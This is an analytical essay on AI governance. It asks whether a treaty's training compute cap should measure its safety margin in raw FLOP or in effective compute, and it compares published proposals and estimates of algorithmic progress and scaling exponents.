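# Effective compute as the unit for an AI training cap's safety margin

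## What is a compute cap margin, and why does its unit matter?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much calculation a developer may use to train an AI model. Several groups have proposed one as the centre of an international treaty. They reason that the most capable models have come from the largest training runs, and that a limit on the size of a run takes effect before a dangerous model exists. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

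The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. For a sense of scale, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work out that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24. Around thirty models had passed 10^25 by that year, and GPT-4 was the first of them, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same draft agreement. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Scher and his co-authors work there.)

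A sensible treaty would set the cap below the level of training compute at which danger begins. The margin is the factor between the two. If training runs became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP and the cap were 10^24, the margin would be 100, or two orders of magnitude. The 10^26 figure is invented because no real one exists. In a post explaining its choice of thresholds, MIRI says that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

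The danger level can also change. The compute a capability requires depends on the training recipe, which is everything else that shapes the result: the model's architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model as it learns), the data, the settings and the later training stages. As recipes improve, a given performance takes less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. A single idea can account for much of this progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own. In the invented example, a recipe ten times better would lower the danger level from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and the margin from 100 to 10, with no change to the treaty. Another tenfold improvement would eliminate the margin.

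So the margin has to cover both uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous with today's algorithms and later improvements in those algorithms. Scher and colleagues want their margin to do both. They chose a level at which they don't expect danger "given current algorithms", and they also describe it as a buffer against algorithmic progress. A better unit could at most help account for that progress, since it wouldn't show how much compute is dangerous today.

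### The published caps

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight more recent proposals and found thresholds in four of them: the MIRI draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and co-authors; and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, with details in its *Appendixes* (2025). The other four proposals focus on verification and do not specify a threshold.

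| Proposal | Largest permitted run | Monitoring or licensing from | Separate rule for post-training | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | None, but monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that raise capability | 10^19 FLOP per second |
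| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The 10^25 figure is the least well supported entry. It comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's table. In their own discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite and that would trigger closer scrutiny, but they don't argue there that it is the right place to stop.

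The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. Part of that gap comes from different aims, since MIRI deliberately set its cap below the 2025 frontier, but a good part must be disagreement about where the danger is. All four proposals set their caps in raw FLOP rather than effective compute, which adjusts for the quality of the training recipe.

Even raw FLOP needs a counting rule. Scher and colleagues use either the plain total of operations or their equivalent in a 16-bit number format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't shrink the count by switching to a less precise format. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any other model that supplied training material. He excludes trial models that people looked at and discarded. The same model could therefore have quite different totals under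 the two drafts.

Post-training is any training that follows the main run, such as fine-tuning on good answers, or reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for it mainly because of models that already exist. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these will be freely available for download. A treaty can't stop people from running them, but it can forbid large modifications. *A Narrow Path* requires its licence for any modification that increases capability and sets no FLOP threshold. Aguirre counts fine-tuning compute toward the model's total.

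Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. The MIRI draft treaty goes further. It bans research that would make training much more efficient, and above 10^22 FLOP it allows only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body may also test new models and revise the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's head can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council (initially the United States and China) approves it.

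Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to go out of date soon and propose an expert panel to revise it. Choosing the new number is the harder part. They suggest that the panel use a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. This is close to effective compute, though they don't use the term.

Lowering the cap makes violations harder to detect, because a violation that takes less compute can be hidden in more places. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a facility with the power of about 10,000 H100s, but one with the power of 100 fits inside a shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

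### Why equal totals can hide unequal models

Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that for a given architecture and training algorithm, compute is directly related to what a model can do, so a developer who cuts compute to get under a threshold generally gets a weaker model. That is one reason to count FLOP. Another is that regulators can estimate compute before a run begins and verify it afterwards, two of the advantages listed in the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. But compute is a reliable guide to capability only when training methods stay the same. Two developers can each use 10^24 FLOP, one with the methods of 2020 and the other with those of 2025, and end up with very different models.

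Regulators could handle that problem on its own by revising the threshold every so often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, acknowledges this in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), an article it wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Its complaint is that training has changed since the European Union drafted its AI Act. At that time, the main training run (pre-training, where a model learns to predict text) made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, so a single sum described a model fairly well. Developers have since added stages that turn compute into capability at very different rates, and nobody understands well how those stages interact.

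The clearest case is reasoning training, which is post-training, largely by reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built from it. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch puts the extra training at less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and estimates that the same amount of further pre-training would barely have moved the scores. An addition of 10 per cent is only about 0.04 orders of magnitude, so it would hardly register under a cap in raw FLOP.

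OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so the 10 per cent is Epoch's best guess, as is the assumption that o1-high started from GPT-4o. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of o1-high's extra training from that of its longer reasoning on each question. In a second example, 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 10 per cent to 71 per cent. This took about a fifth of the pre-training compute of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, or roughly 6×10^23 FLOP. That is six times the post-training limit in the MIRI draft, so the limit would have caught this run, but it would not catch a method that got the same gain from a tenth of the compute.

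Rules also leave some compute out of the total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and most rules count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the compute. Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, raises the same problem. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, which Epoch calls an extreme case. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Biden's executive order, now defunct, did not. Neither includes compute for the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

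Aguirre's accounting rule is meant to close this gap, and it does count the teacher model's compute. Oddly, though, a small model could then break the cap because of the model that generated its training text. The text for phi-4 came from GPT-4o, so phi-4's total would include all of GPT-4o's training compute. Perhaps that is right, if the worry is that capability leaks from large models to small ones. But the total would no longer measure the effort that went into phi-4, and it wouldn't measure how good phi-4 is either.

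After training, a model can still do more without further training if it uses more inference compute, which is the computation a finished model uses while answering, or if it has tools such as a web browser and a coding environment. Epoch's example is OpenAI's o3, which scores well above its unaided result when it has tools. The speed limits in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's essay do apply to computing after training, but they restrict how fast a system may run, and a slower system with more time can still do a great deal of thinking about one problem.

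Epoch does not conclude that compute thresholds are useless. The most capable models will probably continue to appear where developers spend the most, and a rough proxy may be enough for deciding which models to examine more closely. A cap margin requires a more accurate measure. Regulators who use a threshold as a filter can tolerate being wrong by a factor of five about some model, because an evaluation follows. Under a cap with a tenfold margin, the same error uses up about 70% of the margin on a logarithmic scale.

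### The two candidate units

Raw FLOP counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, whatever recipe the developer used. Effective compute is the training compute that a fixed reference recipe would need to match the model on a chosen measure of performance.

In the invented treaty, danger begins at 10^26 FLOP for the reference recipe and the cap is 10^24, so the margin is 100. Suppose a developer has a recipe that is ten times as efficient. Under a cap in raw FLOP, she can still use 10^24 FLOP, which is now equivalent to 10^25 FLOP with the reference recipe, so the margin drops to 10. Under a cap in effective compute, she has to stop at 10^23 raw FLOP, and the margin is still 100.

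The margin is still 100 if the recipe really is ten times better. But suppose the inspectors measured ten and the truth was thirty. Then the developer's 10^23 operations are worth 3×10^24, and the margin is about 33 while everyone believes it to be 100. Any error in the multiplier changes the margin by the same factor. A recipe also may not have a single multiplier, since the same extra training raised o1-high's score by 29 points on one test and 45 on the other. Al Ramiah and colleagues seem to have anticipated this problem, since they ask for a substantial safety margin to cover imprecision in the tests that would adjust their threshold. Developers can also forecast FLOP before training starts, but they can't get a test score until the model exists. By then it may be too late, which is MIRI's whole reason for preferring FLOP to direct limits on capability.

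Changing the unit might hold the margin constant, or it might just move the uncertainty from forecasting future recipes to measuring the multiplier.

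## What does effective compute measure, and relative to what?

Effective compute depends on the choice of a reference recipe, R, and a performance measure, P. Training models with R at many levels of compute and testing each one on P gives a curve, g, where g(C) is the score that R reaches with C FLOP. The effective compute of any other model is the value of C at which g(C) equals that model's score on P.

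Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, reached the same definition using video games. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20, so the score is a poor guide to how much better one agent is than another. They replaced it with the least compute that a family of models needs to reach that score, averaged over random seeds (the element of chance in a training run). A family contains models of several sizes, and training one of the wrong size wastes compute, so g has to follow the best that R can do at each level.

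The compute-equivalent gain is effective compute divided by raw compute. If a model trained with compute C scores better with a new technique, and reaching that score without the technique would have taken compute C', the gain is C' divided by C. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use this ratio to compare improvements across benchmarks, because ten points on a maths test and ten points on a general knowledge quiz aren't comparable. They ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small model taught to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute, so the gain is above 20. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful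 overall as five times the training compute, because a tool like a calculator helps with sums, while more training helps with most things.

That procedure gives one ratio at one scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the ratio to a function f(C), such that the new recipe with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old recipe with C FLOP. A multiplier is the value of f at one particular C. In the simplest case, f is constant and a better recipe shifts the whole curve to the left by a fixed factor, which is how Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws it. In that case, effective compute is raw compute times f.

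When f varies with scale, as it does for some techniques, the conversion is easy to get wrong because the C in f(C) is the reference recipe's compute, not the developer's. Suppose f is 10 at 10^25 FLOP and 20 at 2×10^25. For a developer who spends 10^24, effective compute values of 10^25 and 2×10^25 both satisfy the equation. That can only happen if the reference recipe performs as well as her run at both points, so the reference curve must be flat between them.

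On a curve that keeps rising, her effective compute has only one value. If her raw total is 10^24, and f is 10 at 10^24 and 20 at 2×10^25, her effective compute is 2×10^25. Multiplying her raw total by the f at 10^24 gives 10^25, half the correct figure.

### What the reference recipe has to fix

Gundlach and colleagues list the settings of their reference transformer in a table of two dozen entries, from the activation function to the size of the vocabulary. Even that isn't enough, because a curve needs models of many sizes, and the recipe has to determine how each setting changes as the model grows. A treaty's reference recipe would have to pin down at least the following:

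- The architecture and its proportions. Gundlach and colleagues keep the ratio of width to depth constant at every size.
- The optimiser and the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments during training. The best rate changes with model size. They tried eight rates at each of eleven widths and fitted a rule to the results.
- The split of compute between a bigger model and more training text. They treat one transformer under two different splitting rules as two different recipes.
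- The data, including how often the model sees it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a main run that went over its text 1.73 times on average. Small trial runs need much less text and would normally see all of it fresh, so the company shrank their data supply in proportion.
- The tokeniser, which cuts text into the units that the model predicts.
- The way of counting FLOP. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace part of a well-known disagreement between two studies to the fact that one of them left out the embedding layers, which turn those units into numbers.

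If P is a benchmark, the list also has to cover post-training, the wording of the prompts and the inference compute allowed per question.

### A performance limit expressed in FLOP

With R and P fixed, a model with effective compute E scores g(E). If g is strictly increasing, that score is at most g(X) exactly when E is at most X. Capping effective compute at X therefore permits the same models as capping performance at what R achieves with X, so the cap is a performance limit expressed in FLOP.

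A real curve makes this concrete. Most scaling research uses loss as the performance measure, meaning a model's average error in predicting text, where lower is better. Some of that error is irreducible, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows. For the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, Gundlach and colleagues give the compute needed to reach a loss L as

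C = 5.4×10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

where 1.69 is the irreducible part. With this as the reference, a cap of 10^24 FLOP is a ban on models with a loss below about 1.91. If danger begins at 10^26, it begins at a loss of about 1.80. The hundredfold margin of the invented treaty is a gap of 0.11 in loss.

Compliance doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used. A developer who uses 10^27 FLOP on a recipe too poor to get below 1.91 complies with the cap, while one who gets below 1.91 with 10^22 FLOP violates it. Enforcement also needs only one point on the curve, which requires training R once with 10^24 FLOP, testing it, and publishing the score as the limit. The rest of the curve is needed only to work out how far away the danger is.

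The margin is still stated in FLOP because a gap of 0.11 in loss means nothing to most people, while "a hundred times more compute" gives some idea of the effort between the cap and the danger. But *Training Compute Thresholds*, which advises regulators against using effective compute for now, points out that the unit tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. If a model can be dangerous without scoring well on P, a limit in effective compute won't catch that model.

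### Where the curve runs out

On a benchmark, g can't keep rising, because scores stop at 100 per cent. Suppose R gets every question right at 10^23 FLOP. Every larger R model gets the same score, so a perfect score shows only that a model's effective compute is at least 10^23 FLOP, and a cap of 10^24 measured on that test would permit any model. A reference recipe's performance can also level off well below 100 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues note that f may then be undefined beyond that point, as if the recipe needed infinite compute.

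Loss has a similar problem at low values. Reflection AI calculates multipliers by inverting a fitted loss curve, and its formula works only for losses above the curve's floor. In theory the floor depends only on the text, not the model, but in practice it has to be estimated. Gundlach and colleagues cite values from 1.68 to 2.01 across several data sets. More worryingly, they cite two values for the same data, 1.69 from the Chinchilla study itself and 1.8 from a later group that refitted its results. A loss of 1.80 corresponds to about 10^26 FLOP on the original curve, but it is the floor of the refitted curve, so no finite amount of compute would reach it.

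Gundlach and colleagues found that their results barely depended on which loss floor they chose. But their models were small, with losses of up to 5.3, far above any plausible floor. A treaty would apply to models with losses close to the floor, so the finding may not hold for them.

If a model achieves a lower loss than any run of the reference recipe R, estimating its effective compute requires extrapolating R's loss curve. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) extends the curve in a straight line from the last two reference runs, with loss plotted against the logarithm of compute. Real loss curves flatten out, so the straight line drops too fast and makes R look better than it is. The estimate of effective compute is then too low, which is the unsafe direction. Between two measured points the error is reversed, and Karypis and colleagues warn that straight lines overestimate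 the multiplier there.

A cap requires no extrapolation if R has been run at that level, but the margin does, because the treaty is meant to stop anyone from training a model at the danger level and measuring its score.

### From a gap in loss to a multiplier

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a reducible loss 20 per cent below the reference recipe's at the same compute, its effective-compute multiplier is how many times as much compute the reference recipe would need to match that loss. The reference recipe's reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is training compute and a is the scaling exponent, so the multiplier is (1/0.8)^(1/a).

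Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their transformer. The multiplier is then about 11, and the model's effective compute is 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The Chinchilla study's exponent is 0.154, which gives a multiplier of about 4.3. Both figures relate reducible loss to compute, so they are comparable in that respect. (The Chinchilla study also has exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, which don't belong in this formula. They combine into 0.154 when a developer splits the compute in the best way.)

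Other published exponents stretch the range further. Pearce and Song give 0.155 to 0.178 for the Chinchilla results, and the top of that range makes the multiplier 3.5. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found roughly 0.05 across a large historical collection of models. Their main formula has no irreducible part, but they got similar exponents when they added one. With 0.05 the multiplier would be 87. I would trust that figure least, since

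 it comes from models that many teams trained in different ways, and not from one recipe at several sizes.

The exponent depends on the recipe and the test text, so the gap between 0.093 and 0.154 doesn't mean that one team made a mistake. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the Chinchilla study used a different tokeniser and different data, and that another group with their tokeniser and similar data got 0.092 to 0.106. States that choose R and P are therefore also choosing how loss converts to FLOP.

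At that exchange rate, a 1 per cent error in reducible loss changes effective compute by about 7 per cent with the Chinchilla exponent and 11 per cent with the lower one. But an inspector measures total loss, most of which is irreducible. On the Chinchilla curve at 10^24 FLOP, total loss is 1.91, of which only 0.22 is reducible, so the 20 per cent advantage in the example is a difference of 0.044, or 2.3 per cent of the total. A 1 per cent error in total loss can therefore shift effective compute by a factor of 1.8. At 10^26 FLOP, where the curve is flatter, the same error can shift it by a factor of 3.2.

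Random variation between training runs is much smaller than that. Karypis and colleagues repeated a comparison with three seeds, and their figures imply a typical variation in loss of 0.001 to 0.002. On the Chinchilla curve at 10^24, an error of 0.002 changes effective compute by about 6 per cent. Reflection AI treats changes in compute efficiency below 5 per cent as noise. An error of 6 per cent is negligible against a hundredfold margin, but errors in the exponent, the floor or the extrapolation could use up the margin.

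The margin depends on the exponent too. Lowering loss from 1.91 to 1.80 cuts reducible loss by slightly more than half, which takes about 100 times the compute with an exponent of 0.154 but about 2,000 times with an exponent of 0.093 and the same irreducible loss. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) runs into a related problem when it measures how many data points a reference method would need to match another method. The paper acknowledges that the answer depends strongly on the reference, so it reports only ratios between two methods. A margin is already a ratio, which cancels the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent.

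### Testing the model or weighting its FLOP

The method described so far is the performance method, in which an inspector tests the finished model on P and finds its score on the reference curve. He doesn't need to know how much compute the developer used or what recipe she followed, but he needs access to the model, a test that the developer hasn't gamed, and the reference curve. He also has to wait until the model is finished.

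Developers avoid the delay by testing small models first. Reflection AI tests each proposed change on several models, with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers in use at any one time), and calculates the multiplier at each size. It adopts the change only if the gain is reliable across sizes and does no harm elsewhere. The final model had 23 billion active parameters, and its loss matched the prediction. So a developer can forecast its own effective compute, at least when measured by loss and for a training recipe it has studied closely. The company also reports that models below half a billion active parameters gave little useful signal, so the trial models can't be very small.

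The coefficient method works from the recipe instead. States agree on a factor for each technique, the developer declares her FLOP and techniques, and the inspector multiplies the FLOP by the matching factors. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest these factors might be 1.17 for a newer activation function, 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order, and 1.87 for moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer. A run of 10^24 FLOP with all three would count as about 3.2×10^24. The inspector can calculate this before training starts and without any test, but he needs a truthful account of the recipe and a factor for everything in it.

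Multiplying the factors is the weak point. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of their transformer together, they measured a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, but multiplying the separate factors gave a prediction of 3.55. For the whole step from the LSTM, an older architecture, to the modern transformer, they measured 7.9 against a predicted 21.7. They suspect that the components work best together, so replacing only one loses more efficiency than its share of the combined loss. The models were very small, and using individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the two measurements to 2.7 and 5.9, though both are still below the predictions.

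That error is on the safe side because it makes the cap stricter than intended. A technique missing from the table makes the cap looser, because it counts as a factor of 1 however good it is. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques would help with this.

A cap on effective compute is equivalent to a performance limit only under the performance method. Under the coefficient method, the cap is still a weighted limit on what goes into training. A developer with an excellent unlisted technique could pass the coefficient test and fail the performance test, and one whose many listed techniques work badly together could do the reverse. A treaty that limits effective compute therefore has to specify the method as well as R and P.

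## How is effective compute estimated?

Nobody has trained one fixed recipe at every scale up to the largest models, so there is no complete reference curve from which to read a model's effective compute. Researchers have instead used small training runs of their own, other teams' published results, and benchmark scores. Most of them set out to estimate the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, meaning how many times less compute a given performance takes after a year, rather than the effective compute of a particular model. The rate matters for a treaty because it determines how long a margin in raw FLOP would last. A hundredfold margin would last a little over four years at a rate of 3 times a year, and two years at 10 times a year.

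### Training old and new recipes to the same score

The most direct method is to train an old recipe and a new one until each reaches a chosen score, then divide one FLOP count by the other. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They used the score of their copy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in the field. It scored 79.1 per cent on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. For each later network, they multiplied the FLOP per training image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes the network took to match AlexNet.

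EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes and each pass used half as much compute. Over those seven years, efficiency doubled every 16 months on average, or grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The 44-fold figure depends a good deal on details of the training runs. Under the usual schedule, which made sudden tenfold cuts to the learning rate, many networks reached the target on the 31st pass, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often made the measured gain 2 to 4 times larger without meaningfully changing final accuracy. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent by pass 62 of 90. If its training had stopped there, the figure would have been 30.

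Progress on other tasks was faster. Hernandez and Brown calculated from published figures that machine translation needed 61 times less compute after three years, or about 4 times less each year. The board game Go needed 8 times less after one year, though a single research group did most of that work.

All these figures measure how much less compute a new recipe needs to match an old one's performance. Effective compute instead measures how much extra compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) examines whether the two are the same. They are equal if the new recipe shifts the whole curve of performance against compute by a constant factor, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

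Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute by how far 2012 models would have to be scaled up to match those of 2018. They estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5-million-fold over that period, which is the 300,000-fold growth in raw compute multiplied by a 25-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance. They thought the factor of 25 was probably too low, because older methods may be extremely inefficient at new tasks. For example, they suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

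Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on language models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained a small version of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps, noted its final loss, and counted how many steps a version with a newer technique took to reach that loss. Each step uses about the same amount of compute for a given model size, so 50,000 divided by that count is the compute-equivalent gain.

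They tested layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range), a newer encoding of word order, and FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out the attention calculation on a chip. Together these gave a gain of 3.48 in a model of about 50 million parameters, and 1.80 in one of about 110 million. Multiplying the separate gains would predict 3.65 and 1.92. So the factors very nearly did multiply here, unlike in the tests by Gundlach and colleagues, which is mildly good news for the coefficient method. It is only mild because FlashAttention contributed almost nothing in FLOP, which leaves two techniques that could have interfered with each other. (FlashAttention did cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Neither raw nor effective compute registers a saving of that sort.)

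At least one pair of figures in the paper can't both be right. For sparse attention, in which each word attends to only some of the earlier ones, the larger model's lowest loss is 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542. That requires a gain of at least 1 under the paper's definition, but the paper reports a gain of 0.964.

For bigger changes, Sanderson and colleagues relied on other people's results. They estimated the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times, using figures from the paper that introduced it. The best earlier system for English-to-French translation took 7.7×10^19 FLOP, and a transformer did at least as well with 3.3×10^18, a ratio of 23. The upper figure compares a single larger transformer with an ensemble, which combines the answers of several networks. Ensembles use a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy, so the 50 probably overstates the transformer's gain.

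Controlled comparison gives the cleanest evidence of any method here, because the experimenter decides what changes between runs. But it covers only the techniques that researchers thought to test, at sizes they could afford. Sanderson and colleagues don't derive a yearly rate from it, and doing so from a handful of techniques would be hard.

### Fitting one curve to many published models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* used results that already existed. The team gathered figures from around 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and ended up with about 231 models for which they knew the size, the amount of training text, the publication date and the loss on a standard test set. The test sets came from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The team then fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law with time added:

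L = E + A / (N·e^(nt))^α + B / (D·e^(dt))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the number of years since a reference date. E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants that fix the shape of the curve. The new parts, n and d, make a model from a year later behave as if it had e^n times as many parameters and e^d times as much text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d.

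The team tried around 90 versions of this formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or growth of about 2.7 times a year. Versions whose exponents change over time predicted almost as well, so the data can't show whether better recipes shift the curve sideways or make it steeper.

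Small errors in the doubling time compound into large errors in the total. Doubling every 8.4 months for nine years gives a factor of about 7,400, but the two ends of the interval give 190 and 17 million. The usual figure of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023 uses a somewhat faster doubling time, pooled from the ten best versions. Later papers often date it from 2012, but the earliest model in the data with known training compute is from 2014. The team call this extrapolation naive, and their data contain no direct comparison showing a gain of even 10,000.

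The method goes back to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which fitted a similar formula to a hundred image networks and found that better algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months. Hernandez and Brown had found a doubling time of 16 months on the same benchmark, but they measured only the compute saved in reaching AlexNet's score, while a regression averages over many levels of performance. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that this averaging requires a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

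A more basic limitation for a treaty is that recipe quality in the formula depends only on the date, so two models published on the same day get the same multiplier, however different their recipes. Negotiators could use the formula to estimate roughly how fast a margin is shrinking, but inspectors couldn't use it to compare two developers' recipes.

### When recipe quality and compute go together

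Taken literally, the formula implies that Anthropic, xAI and university laboratories all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this simplification also distorts the estimated rate of algorithmic progress if recipes differ within a year and the difference is related to how much data or compute a developer uses.

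A regression that doesn't account for training recipes could understate or overstate algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best recipes also run the largest training runs, the regression attributes all of the large runs' advantage to size and understates progress. But a developer with a better recipe may not need a large run to outperform its competitors. In that case, the regression underestimates the benefit of size and overstates progress.

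Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and data sizes of the real models and an invented rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between recipe quality and data size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much recipe quality is assumed to vary, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

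There is some evidence for the second case. In experiments with a fixed recipe, where this bias can't arise, the exponent for data is about 0.37. The regression put it at about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate about nine times too large. (The 0.37 is the figure from the group that refitted the Chinchilla results. The Chinchilla study's own 0.28 would make it seven times.)

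Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The regression team attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The correction also looks too large when taken literally. The ninefold factor divides the exponent of growth, so if it applied to the whole rate and not just to the data term, the 22,000-fold gain over nine years would shrink to about 3-fold. That is hard to reconcile with the translation results, where the transformer alone gave a gain of 20-fold or more. The objection does show that the regression's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months is too narrow, because it covers noise in the data but not this kind of bias.

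Whitfill's remedies are experiments that randomly vary compute or algorithms, or an outside event that changes how much compute developers have but not their training recipes. Neither exists yet at a useful scale.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on old test sets leaves out most of what makes a recent model capable, and any single benchmark soon runs out of room at the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by combining many benchmarks into a capability index. They are researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and their first equation is

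score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes all have to be estimated from 1,324 scores, which cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible pairings are missing, which is tolerable because different models have taken some of the same benchmarks. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links the two models. A standard fitting procedure finds the values that together best match the known scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty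 of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65.

Neither dates nor training compute enter into these values. Compute comes in with the second equation:

C = k·ln(F) + b

F is the model's training compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the capability a developer gains by multiplying compute by e, about 2.7. The constant b measures the quality of the recipe, since a model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same capability.

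To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that share a recipe but differ in compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The estimates of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. Using that average, they worked out b for the other models. Among those at the frontier of capability when released, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

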